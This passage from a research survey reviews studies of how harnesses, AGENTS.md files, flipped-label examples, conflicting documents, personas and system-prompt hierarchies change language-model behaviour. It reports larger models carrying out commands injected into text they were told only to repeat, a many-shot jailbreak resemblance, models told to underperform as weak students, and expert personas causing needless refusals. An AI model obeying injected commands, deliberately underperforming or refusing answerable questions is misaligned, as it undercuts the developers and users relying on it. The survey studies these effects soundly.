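| Special handling of negated questions | 45 | 78.2% | 69.3% |
| Extracting facts into a fixed structure | 29 | 79.0% | 73.6% |
| Solving some questions with code | 31 | 77.5% | 75.0% |
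| Making the model reason step by step | 45 | 76.5% | 75.8% |
| A second pass to verify answers | 7 | 67.9% | 77.5% |

Prompts that made the model reason step by step were associated with a difference of only 0.7 points. The harnesses differed in many other ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of any technique. For instance, weaker builders might have been more likely to add a verification pass.

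Qian and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to code, to routing (sending each question to a procedure written for its benchmark) and to strict control of the answer format. The evidence is strongest for code. All 57 harnesses controlled the format and 54 used routing, so there were almost no harnesses without these features for comparison. Both features probably prevented many errors, but the study can't show how many.

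Harnesses worked better when the model that built them reasoned more. As Opus 4.7's effort setting rose from low to extra-high, the harnesses it built raised GPT-5.4-mini's average from 71.1% to 85.6%. Harnesses that relied only on prompts gave smaller but more consistent gains than those that used code, where a single logic error could change a benchmark score by tens of points.

### Why the two experiments disagree

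The results disagree partly because the models had different amounts of room to improve. Opus scored 56% on Level 2 of GAIA with ReAct, which left plenty of room, while Gemini-3.5-flash had almost none on MuMA-ToM. On Level 1 of GAIA, changing the scaffold made little difference. Opus scored between 81% and 84% with all three scaffolds, excluding the spoiled runs.

But headroom can't be the whole explanation, because Haiku had more of it than Opus. Haiku scored 31% on Level 2 with ReAct, and moving to Planner-Actor-Rater removed 28% of its errors, compared with 63% of Opus's. If the scaffold's structure caused these gains, Opus was better able to use it. If the tools caused them, Opus may have been better at searching the web than at navigating a browser.

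The two kinds of scaffold also did different jobs. BigToM's stories come from templates, so a builder could write a program that worked out the answer from whether a character had seen the change. Such a program helps most when the target lacks the skill it replaces. A GAIA question might instead depend on a fact from a particular web page and a number from an attached file, and none of Starace's scaffolds contained code to answer it. They organized the work, but the model still had to do each step, so a model that couldn't do the steps would gain little from the better organization.

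A more capable model could therefore gain less from a harness that replaces a skill and more from one that organizes long work. Qian and colleagues' results support the first half well. The evidence for the second half comes largely from the GAIA comparison in which the tools differed, and the comparison with equal tools does not support it. A proper test would need the same models and tools throughout, reasoning switched on, and tasks that code alone cannot solve.

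### Instruction files for coding agents

Many software projects now include a file for coding agents, often called AGENTS.md, that describes how the project is organized, which tools to use and how to run its tests. More than 60,000 public projects have one. These files add text without changing the agent's code or tools, so they test written instructions more directly than a whole harness does.

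Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four coding agents with and without context files such as AGENTS.md. They used 300 tasks from popular Python projects that had no such file and 138 tasks from lesser-known projects whose developers had written one. For both sets, they also had each agent generate a file using the method recommended by the agent's developer. The table shows success rates on the 138 tasks.

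| Model | No file | File generated by a model | File written by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

The developers' files helped the weakest model most, by 7.9 points, and lowered the score of the strongest, Sonnet, by 2.9, as we would expect from expertise reversal. But each success rate has a standard error of about 4 points, each agent tried each task only once, and Sonnet's loss was four tasks. Across all four models, the developers' files raised success by 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The generated files made no significant difference on either set of tasks.

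The agents did follow the files, and their behaviour changed a lot with little or no gain in performance. They used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when none did. Part of that difference may arise because projects that mention uv are the ones that use it, but the agents also ran more tests and read more files when given instructions. The generated files raised costs by 20% on one set of tasks and 23% on the other. The developers' files increased reasoning tokens by 20% for GPT-5.2 and only 2% for GPT-5.1 mini, so the stronger model changed its behaviour more by this measure.

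One reason is that the files often repeated what an agent could find elsewhere in the project. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the other documentation, the generated files raised success by an average of 2.7 points across the three agents they tested. Overviews of a project's structure did not help agents find the relevant files faster. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting these files to requirements an agent could not learn from the project itself, such as an unusual coding convention. They tested only Python, which models know well, and instructions might be more useful for less common languages.

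Having stronger models write the text did not make it more useful either. When GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3 used files written by the two stronger models, their success rose by about 2 points on one set of tasks and fell by about 3 on the other. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, stronger builders generally produced much better harnesses, but they could write programs as well as instructions. The tasks were also very different, so the comparison only suggests that code made the difference.

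How an agent receives a context file might matter too. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) notes that an earlier study of OpenAI's Codex agents found efficiency gains from these files but did not control for how the agents received the text. The 2026 paper compares loading a whole file at the start with giving the agent a hint about where to look.

### Second agents and safety scores

Some scaffolds have one agent check another's work or divide a task among several. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether such scaffolds change how safely models behave, using 60,112 scored answers from six models. The questions covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's opinion to please them) and whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

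Gringras compared direct questions with three scaffolds. The first was a ReAct loop with simple tools. In the second, a critic (the same model with a different system prompt) reviewed the first answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the model could then revise it. In the third, called map-reduce, the model split a question into parts, answered each separately and combined the results. The table gives each model's average safety score on direct questions and the change in points with each scaffold.

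| Model | Asked directly | ReAct | With a critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

Gemini's average leaves out sycophancy, on which the other models scored lowest, so it is not comparable with theirs. Safety scores do not measure capability, and the table does not show stronger models becoming consistently more or less sensitive to scaffolds. On the sycophancy questions alone, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama's by 18.8.

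ReAct and the critic each lowered the overall score by only 0.8 points. ReAct could change little because the models used a tool in only about a quarter of those runs. The critic still raised accuracy on the truthfulness questions from 83.5% to 87.6% and the share of non-sycophantic answers by 2.1 points. Together with Starace's results, this suggests that adding a second role can help with particular faults but is not a general improvement. Planner-Actor-Rater did much better than a fixed plan for Haiku, about the same for Opus and worse for Gemini at Level 2.

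Map-reduce lowered the overall score by 7.3 points, but much of this drop probably came from lost information. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and the agents answering the separate parts almost never saw the options. On the truthfulness questions, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 64.2%. In a smaller experiment, Gringras gave three agents the whole question and combined their answers. On multiple-choice questions, this scaffold and direct questioning each got 772 of 1,100 right. This shows that using several agents need not lower the score, but it does not prove that the missing options caused the drop under map-reduce, because the scaffolds were different.

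Gringras used Opus 4.6 to build much of the testing software, which could have affected that model's results. With Opus's results excluded, the loss from map-reduce was 5.6 points.

A scaffold's instructions can also conflict with other text in the prompt. Gringras considered testing another scaffold, the Recursive Language Model, and put a benchmark's restrictive instructions in its system prompt. In all ten trials with GPT-5.2, those instructions stopped the scaffold from working as designed.

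## Examples that contradict what the model already knows

When a harness contains code, it is hard to tell how much the harness's text influences the model. A cleaner test uses a text-only prompt that contradicts what the model learned in training. If the model then gives the answer the prompt supports, its stored knowledge can't be the reason. One such experiment from 2023 provided the clearest early evidence that prompts can gain influence as models get larger.

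It tested in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt while its weights stay the same. Examples can show the model which task is meant, so that it applies what it learned in training about, say, good and bad reviews. They can also let the model learn which labels go with which inputs. With ordinary examples, both processes lead to the same answers, so they can't be told apart. In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues had found that giving the examples random labels barely lowered models' scores, which suggested that models relied mostly on what they had learned in training.

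### A prompt with the labels swapped

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, separated the two by flipping the labels. A short prompt of this kind might contain four labeled reviews and a fifth for the model to label:

| Review | Label in the prompt |
|---|---|
| A warm, funny film | negative |
| Two hours wasted | positive |
| The cast is superb | negative |
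| Dull from start to finish | positive |
| A joy to watch | ? |

Given a positive review, a model that relies on the usual meaning of the labels answers "positive", while one that follows the examples answers "negative". The experiment scored answers against the true labels, so following the examples counted as an error. A model that understood every review would score 100% by ignoring the examples and 0% by following them, while guessing would score 50%.

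Real models misread some reviews. Suppose a model judges a share a of them correctly and reverses its judgment, as the examples suggest, in a share f of cases. Then

accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f, which gives f = (a − accuracy) / (2a − 1)

If a model can't do the task at all, a and its accuracy are both 50%, whatever the value of f. The test can then make a weak model seem to resist the prompt when it doesn't understand the reviews.

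### Results by family and size

The prompts contained 16 examples of each label, written as bare input-output pairs. They covered six classification tasks with two labels each, such as judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and recognizing duplicate questions.

| Family | Models | Accuracy with every label flipped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million to 175 billion parameters | Fell to about chance, but not clearly below |
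| InstructGPT | Five models, sizes unpublished | 22.5% for text-davinci-002 |
| Codex | Three models, sizes unpublished | Well below chance for the largest |
| PaLM | 8, 62 and 540 billion | As low as 31% |
| Flan-PaLM (PaLM with instruction tuning) | 8, 62 and 540 billion | Never below chance |

Text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with correct labels, so the formula implies it followed the flipped labels about 84% of the time. Small models' scores changed much less and often stayed above 50%. Exceptions included the task of separating subjective from objective sentences, on which even small models tended to follow the flipped labels.

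The blind spot explains some of this pattern, since the largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance on two of the tasks even with correct labels. But the blind spot can't explain the result for text-curie-001, a mid-sized InstructGPT model. When Jerry Wei and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with "foo" and "bar", this model labeled 94% of movie reviews correctly, so it could classify the reviews and learn new labels from examples. When they flipped the original labels instead, it followed the examples 74 percentage points less often, so the usual meaning of the labels prevailed.

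Larger models also generally did better with meaningless labels. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, PaLM scored at about chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above chance with 540 billion. Additional examples helped larger models more.

Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, had mixed effects. It raised the 8-billion-parameter PaLM model's average score with meaningless labels by 9.6 points, almost to the level of the 62-billion-parameter version. But it made all three model sizes less likely to follow flipped labels, probably because the tuning tasks used labels with their normal meanings.

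All of these models date from 2022 or earlier, and none was a reasoning model. PaLM provides the best evidence about scale because its three versions differ only in size, whereas text-davinci-002 and the largest GPT-3 model also differ in training.

### An override rate that had to be zero

A later study reached a much stronger conclusion about small models. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters up to eight flipped examples and concluded that they could not override the normal meaning of labels. The study used four measures:

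- Accuracy is the share of answers that match the true label.
- Prior alignment is the share that match the model's own answer without examples.
- Prompt alignment is the share that match the label the examples favor.
- The semantic override rate is the share that match both the true label and the label the examples favor.

The override rate could only be zero, though Krishna Kumar presents the zero for every model and task as the key finding. To count as an override, an answer must match both the true label and the label that the flipped examples favor. If a review is positive, the flipped examples favor "negative", and no answer can match both. A model that followed the flipped examples perfectly would therefore also score zero.

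Elsewhere the paper describes the override rate as correctness under the flipped mapping, which is what prompt alignment measures. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B had a prompt alignment of 52.6% on movie reviews. Applying the formula above to the study's accuracy figures for the same reviews, with eight examples in the prompt, gives an estimate for every model.

| Model | Accuracy, correct examples | Accuracy, flipped examples | Estimated share of flipped answers (f) |
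|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 84.2% | 66.9% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90.7% | 81.6% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 93.1% | 63.0% | 35% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90.7% | 55.8% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.8% | 60.9% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.0% | 52.1% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5% | 47.4% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 91.9% | 37.4% | 65% |

An estimate near 50% could also mean that the conflicting labels made the model answer at random. But the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell clearly below chance, so it was partly following the flipped labels. It also followed them more than its instruction-tuned version did, which agrees with the PaLM results. The Gemma models show no steady trend with size.

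More examples might have produced more flipped answers. The base Llama model's accuracy fell from 66.4% with four flipped examples to 37.4% with eight, and Jerry Wei and colleagues had used 32. The prompts also still told the model to classify each review's sentiment as positive or negative, so a model that gave the true label was following the instruction but ignoring the examples. Using different models and tasks, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models of just over a billion parameters could learn flipped labels. Still, overriding a label's meaning seems to take a lot of evidence. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model needed substantially more examples to adopt flipped labels than to adopt a persona.

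### Larger models that repeated what they had memorized

Other experiments found the opposite effect of scale. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest for tasks on which language models do worse as they grow. In *Inverse Scaling* (2023), Ian McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues describe the 11 winners from 99 submissions. In three of them, a prompt conflicts with something the model has memorized:

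- Memo Trap asks for a variation on a well-known phrase, such as a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy".
- Resisting Correction asks the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including a mistake such as "prios" for "priors".
- Redefine gives a familiar symbol a new meaning. If π is 462, for instance, its first digit is 4.

The test compared the probabilities a model gave to two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. On Memo Trap, accuracy fell steadily with size in most model families, and GPT-4 scored below every GPT-3 model. On Redefine, the largest model in every family did worse than the smallest. Instruction tuning didn't reliably help, and the decline on Resisting Correction was steeper in two instruction-tuned families.

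A second kind of failure arose because larger models responded more to text in the prompt. In a task called Prompt Injection, the model had to repeat or capitalize sentences and ignore any commands inside them. Very small models couldn't do this and mid-sized ones could, but larger ones began to carry out the commands. Their scores fell because the commands had gained influence, even though the prompt as a whole had not lost any.

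*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) found a similar effect in programming. After a line of Python swapped the names of two built-in functions, "len" and "print", large models still preferred code that used the names with their usual meanings.

Some of these trends reversed at a larger scale. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Jason Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the contest's tasks on PaLM models trained with up to five times as much computation as the largest model in the contest. Performance fell and then rose again on six of the 11 tasks, kept falling on four and rose throughout on one. The table shows accuracy on the three memory tasks, with the original prompt and with one solved example added.

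| Task and prompt | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap, original | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
| Memo Trap, added example | 55.9% | 38.3% | 44.1% | 57.8% |
| Resisting Correction, original | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% |
| Resisting Correction, added example | 95.2% | 90.9% | 96.6% | 98.4% |
| Redefine, original | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
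| Redefine, added example | 64.8% | 68.2% | 67.1% | 69.1% |

With the original prompts, the largest model (540 billion parameters) still did worse than the smallest on all three tasks, even where scores had turned upward. But adding one example to the prompt raised the largest model's scores by 16 to 25 points, while the smallest model gained at most 3 and lost 7 on Redefine. The largest model was therefore more likely than the smallest to fall back on memorized text, but it also responded more to a small addition to the prompt.

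Jason Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor" task, such as completing a famous quote. In their explanation, which they didn't test, small models can do neither task, mid-sized models do the distractor, and only large models can ignore it and do what the prompt asks.

The effect persisted in models released after 2022. In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) gave physical constants and units of measure new values and found that larger models did worse and were more confident in their wrong answers. Changing the prompt affected the results but didn't stop models from using the memorized values. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) likewise found that larger models relied more on stored knowledge in question answering and programming. This tendency was strongest for facts the models had learned well, such as the capitals of countries.

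### Two effects of capability

Greater capability probably strengthens both stored knowledge and the ability to use the prompt. Which effect is stronger can depend on how much evidence the prompt contains.

A simple model shows how. Suppose a model's log-odds of giving the prompt's answer, the natural logarithm of the probability of that answer divided by the probability of the usual one, are

log-odds = n × e − m

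where n is the number of examples, e is how much the model learns from each one and m is the strength of its stored knowledge. Take a small model with e = 0.1 and m = 2, and a large one with e = 0.3 and m = 3. These numbers are invented.

| Examples in the prompt | Small model gives the prompt's answer | Large model gives the prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 6% |
| 16 | 40% | 86% |

The large model follows the prompt less than the small one when given one example, but much more when given 16. The same two models could therefore show inverse scaling on Memo Trap, where the prompt is one short instruction, and the opposite trend on a prompt with dozens of flipped labels. The balance between context and memory is also hard to predict by inspecting the network. Researchers have identified attention heads that favor each, but *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) notes evidence that these heads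 can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, so the net effect has to be measured for each kind of prompt.

### Documents that contradict stored facts

More recent experiments have measured it with documents. These matter because many applications give a model search results or company files that may be newer than its training data. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) showed five models a false sentence about a film, book or person and then asked about it. Without further instruction, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 98.4% of the time. When it had already answered the question earlier in the conversation, the rate fell to 84.0% overall and 71.0% for the best-known facts.

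In another test with 100 questions, the prompt told the models which source to trust. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the document's answer every time. The table shows the results when they were told to use their own knowledge instead.

| Model | Still followed the document | Behavioural shift between the two instructions | Followed it on the best-known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
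| GPT-5.5 | 6.1% | 93.9 points | 3.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% | 92.4 points | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8% | 88.2 points | 3.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.6% | 49.4 points | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.8% | 29.2 points | 39.4% |

A one-sentence instruction almost completely reversed the behaviour of the first three models. Part of the difference between models comes from what they know, since a model can't answer from a fact it never learned. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered 62.0% of a larger set of these questions correctly and DeepSeek V3 39.6%. But the gap remained on the best-known facts, so DeepSeek and Llama probably also complied less with the instruction. The five models come from different developers, so this is weak evidence about capability itself.

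Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found a strong model much harder to direct. They first identified each model's beliefs, then gave it passages that agreed with or contradicted them, followed by multiple-choice questions. When told to rely on its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with passages that agreed with its beliefs, 71.8% with implausible passages that contradicted them, and 33.7% with plausible passages that contradicted them. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with ones that agreed with its beliefs, a larger drop than for any of the five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

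Differences in the test materials may explain much of the disagreement with Jeripity Venkata's results. Jeripity Venkata used single sentences, some of them absurd (one made an Assyrian king the father of the American senator Rand Paul), and warned the models that the document might contain errors. Sun, Bai and Dredze used whole passages and took their plausible alternatives from questions with more than one acceptable answer. A model that changed its answer after reading such a passage did not follow the instruction, but its new answer was not necessarily false.

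Stored knowledge can also interfere when a model grades other models' work. In one of Sun, Bai and Dredze's examples, the question was whether a person can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "yes". The answer being graded agreed, but repeated a passage that recommended motor oil. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous, although its task was only to check whether the answer matched the reference.

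## System prompts that set a persona or compete with the user

Flipped labels and false documents compete with facts a model learned in training. A system prompt can also compete with the character a model learned in training, as when a company tells a polite assistant to play a rude shopkeeper. It can also compete with a user who asks for the opposite of what the company wants. Responses to such prompts often can't be scored as right or wrong, so most of the experiments measure behavioural shift or compliance.

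### Measuring how far a persona moves a model

*Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) introduces a steerability index for personas. The index uses statements from an Anthropic dataset on 32 traits, such as agreeableness, political liberalism and the belief that ends justify means. The system prompt told the model to abide by one or more statements expressing a trait or its opposite. The model then answered yes or no when asked whether it would say other statements about the same trait.

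The answers give an estimate of how likely the model is to show the trait. Call this b without any steering statements (the baseline), u after statements in favor of the trait, and d after statements against it. If the extremes are 0 and 1, a simplified version of the index is

upward steerability = u − b

downward steerability = b − d

The full version treats each of these values as a probability distribution and uses the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. It then divides this distance by the distance between the two extremes.

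Suppose a model's baseline score for agreeableness is 0.8. One friendly statement raises it to 0.9, and one hostile statement lowers it to 0.3. Upward steerability is then 0.1 and downward steerability is 0.5. Each depends on the baseline, but the baseline cancels out of their sum, 0.6, which is the difference between the scores under the two opposite prompts (u − d).

The table gives the results for personality traits with a single steering statement.

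| Model | Upward | Downward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3-medium | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Granite 13B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Granite 7B | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

The developer mattered more than size in how steerable the models were. The two Llama models were the most steerable and IBM's two Granite models were the least. The larger model was more steerable in both the Phi-3 and Granite pairs, but the 8-billion-parameter Llamas moved more than twice as far as the 13-billion-parameter Granite.

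Prompts moved all six models further down than up, probably mostly because of high baselines rather than resistance to upward steering. Llama 3 8B started at 0.978 for agreeableness, so no prompt could have raised that score by more than about 0.02. Its average baseline across the 32 traits was about 0.75, leaving about 0.25 of the scale above and 0.75 below. Its average shifts across four groups of traits were 0.22 up and 0.56 down. The baseline and shift averages weight the traits differently, so the comparison is rough, but prompts seem to have moved the model's scores through most of the available range in both directions.

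More statements generally moved the models further, and the more advanced models levelled off sooner. Miehling and colleagues suggest these models need fewer statements to infer what the writer wants. Phi-3-medium sometimes moved back as the number of statements grew. A long list of statements resembles a known attack that fills a prompt with examples of bad behaviour, so a defence against that attack might also weaken an ordinary persona.

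Yes-or-no answers may not match how a model behaves in conversation, though a few open-ended tests gave similar results. One question asked Llama 3 8B whether it often started arguments. Without a persona, it replied that it was an AI assistant and had no personal interactions. After it was given one persona statement about ignoring other people's needs, it said it loved to "stir the pot".

### Strengthening a system prompt

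A writer can describe a persona in a system prompt but has no direct way to set how strongly the model should commit to it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, added such a control. Before a model picks each token, it gives every candidate a score, called a logit. Their method calculates these scores twice, once with the persona prompt and once with a default prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant", and exaggerates the difference:

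new score = persona score + α × (persona score − default score)

When α is 0, the persona prompt works as usual. Suppose a model playing a six-year-old can describe the melting point of iron with an exact temperature or as "really hot". The persona prompt gives these options scores of 3 and 2, and the default prompt gives them 5 and 1. With α at 0, the model picks "really hot" 27% of the time. With α at 1, the scores become 1 and 3, and the model picks "really hot" 88% of the time.

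The table shows the results on Miehling's index with one steering statement, averaged over traits.

| Model | Sum with the plain prompt | Sum with α = 2 | Gain | Share of remaining room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 46% |
| Olmo 32B | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 47% |

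The model with the lowest baseline gained the most, but it also had the most room to improve. As a share of that room, the less steerable models gained no more than the others. The pattern also didn't hold on IFEval, a test of simple instructions about format and length. Qwen 7B started lowest there and gained 1.2 points with α at 1, while Llama started 8 points higher and gained 8.5.

The first column of figures is more informative about capability. Under a plain prompt, persona steerability rose with each step up in size within the Qwen family. With five statements instead of one, the three models scored 0.85, 0.92 and 0.91. The larger models' advantage was therefore mostly that they needed less text to take on a persona.

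They were no better at pretending to be bad at something. Dong and colleagues told the models to answer math problems as a strong or a weak student.

| Model | Accuracy as a strong student | As a weak student | As a weak student with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 91.0% | 88.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 92.5% | 91.0% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.0% | 94.5% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 43.0% | 12.5% |
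| Olmo 32B | 89.0% | 19.0% | 10.5% |

The Qwen models barely played the role of a weak student when given a plain prompt, and the largest changed least. Olmo, which is as large as the largest Qwen model, played the role convincingly with a plain prompt, so neither size nor prompting itself kept the Qwen models from playing it.

The method also lowered Qwen 14B's accuracy as a strong student, from 92.5% to 75.5% with α at 2, so some of its errors as a weak student were probably real mistakes. In another test, a system prompt restricted the model to one subject, such as medicine. Strengthening the prompt raised Llama's refusal rate for questions on other subjects from 18% to 81%, but the share of legitimate questions it accepted fell from 99% to 44%.

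### General aims and exact words

A persona prompt can state a broad aim or prescribe exact wording. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* tested prompts at three levels of detail. The broadest might ask the model to express autonomy, the next to do so by emphasizing its own choices, and the most specific to include the word "self-authored".

Prompting worked about equally well at all three levels, from broadest to finest, on Gemma 2 9B, averaging around 3 out of 4 on a combined score for the target, the user's request and fluency. The best activation steering method fell from 2.94 at the broadest level to 1.72 at the finest, and two others fell almost to zero. Prompting did poorly in one case, when Llama 3.1 8B had to use specific language features. Its score for expressing the target fell from 3.01 at the middle level to 1.89 at the finest, but adding three examples to the prompt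 raised it to 2.86. The three models in the study had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether steerability changes with capability.

### Prompts that change a model's values

Playing a weak student conflicts with a model's habit of being helpful, while other personas conflict with its values. For *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), Samway, Takagi and colleagues wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, for example by detaining people without charge after threats to infrastructure. They translated the scenarios into seven other languages and asked models whether each action was acceptable. Another model rated the answers from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse).

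One system prompt cast the model as "a staunch defender of individual rights and personal freedoms", and another as an equally staunch defender of government authority. The steerability score was the difference between the average ratings under the two prompts, with a maximum of 4. In English, the score averaged 3.10 across models. Most models would argue nearly opposite positions on human rights after a one-sentence change to the system prompt.

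The persona prompts moved Gemma 3 27B most. Without a persona, its average endorsement of restrictions was 2.27, among the lowest of any model, but as a defender of government authority it came close to 5. Its default answers therefore did not predict how easily a prompt could change them. Claude Sonnet 4 moved least, averaging only 2.4 in English even with that persona, so its steerability score could not have exceeded 1.4.

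Samway and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within three families: Qwen 3 from 8 to 235 billion parameters, Gemma 3 from 4 to 27 billion, and Mistral from 12 to 123 billion. The prompts' effects looked broadly similar across sizes within each family, and Gemma was highly steerable at every size. The researchers compared the results visually and could not rule out an effect of scale.

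### Expert personas

Prompting guides, including some from AI companies, often recommend telling a model that it is an expert. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), the fourth Prompting Science Report from Wharton, tested whether this makes answers more accurate. It asked six models the 198 science questions from the earlier reports and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry, repeating each question 25 times per prompt.

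No expert persona significantly improved any model's accuracy on the science questions, even when the expertise matched the subject. On the other set, five of the six models showed no significant improvement from any expert persona, and nine differences were significantly negative. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash improved, with higher accuracy under all five expert personas and a gain of 8.9 points with the engineer. The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash had no such gains.

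Personas with little knowledge could make answers worse. On the science questions, o4-mini did worse as a layperson, a young child or a toddler "who thinks the moon is made of cheese". GPT-4o did worse as the toddler. But the young child persona raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 points. With so many combinations of model and persona, a few such results could arise by chance.

An expert persona tells a model how to sound but adds no knowledge of the subject, so it doesn't help a model that is already trying to answer correctly. It can lower accuracy more easily than raise it, because a model can withhold what it knows. If a museum tells a model to explain the tides as a pirate, every sentence may change in style while the facts stay the same. The behavioural shift is then 100 points and the performance gain is zero. Basil and colleagues suggest that personas may still be useful for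 tone and perspective, but they did not measure either.

When the prompt gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the role of an expert in an unrelated field, the model refused to answer an average of 10.6 out of 25 times per question, typically on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. As with Khan's rules for arithmetic, following the prompt more closely meant performing worse.

### How a system prompt gets its authority

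Researchers use the term "instruction hierarchy" for the ranking of system text above user text. The version OpenAI researchers proposed in 2024 also places the earlier conversation below the user's message, and tool output last.

The labels that mark who wrote a message are only tokens, so developers have to train models to respect them. The simplest way is to fine-tune a model on conversations with conflicting instructions, where the desired answer follows the higher-ranking instruction. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) note in *How Language Models Choose Sides* that other researchers have built the ranking into how the model encodes its input, but that such approaches often teach superficial shortcuts instead of a real distinction between roles.

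Developers often use one model to judge another's answers. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that these judges tend to prefer an answer that follows the user over one that follows the system prompt. On examples from an older test of conflicts between the two, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. Rewarding a model according to these judges could teach it to disregard system prompts.

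### Larger models and conflicting instructions

That older test was *IHEval*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025). It contains 3,538 examples across nine tasks. In one task, the system message is an instruction to extract the verbs from the user's text, but the user asks for a Spanish translation. Claude 3 Sonnet sometimes listed the verbs in Spanish, which counted as a failure.

Zhang and colleagues first tested each model with all the instructions in a single message and no conflicts between them. GPT-4o scored 91.9% on this test, but 70.0% when the instructions conflicted. GPT-4o-mini fell from 89.6% to 44.3%, and Llama 3.1 70B from 92.3% to 14.0%. The Llama model could do the tasks, but it almost never prioritized the system message.

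Larger models generally scored higher in conflicts, but outside the GPT and Qwen 2 families, conflicts also tended to lower their scores by more. Suppose a small model scores 60% without a conflict and 30% with one, while a large model scores 85% and 40%. The large model follows the system message more often in a conflict, but its score drops by 45 points instead of 30. Sometimes the smaller model scored higher, as when Claude 3 Haiku beat the larger Claude 3 Sonnet on five of the nine tasks.

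Models that failed these tests were usually still following one of the prompts. In the formatting tasks, 87% of the errors came from obeying only the lower-ranking instruction. Better instruction-following helps the user as much as the developer unless training has taught the model which of them to obey. Explaining the ranking in the system message made little difference to the three models Zhang and colleagues tried it on.

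In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) found even weaker effects of model size. They gave six models 100 writing tasks with pairs of incompatible constraints, such as a system message that required at least ten sentences and a user who asked for fewer than five. The table shows how often the models followed only the system message's constraint in the shorter prompts. In the last column, the system message also told the model that it must always follow that constraint.

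| Model | One constraint, no conflict | Conflict | Conflict with added emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| Llama 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% |

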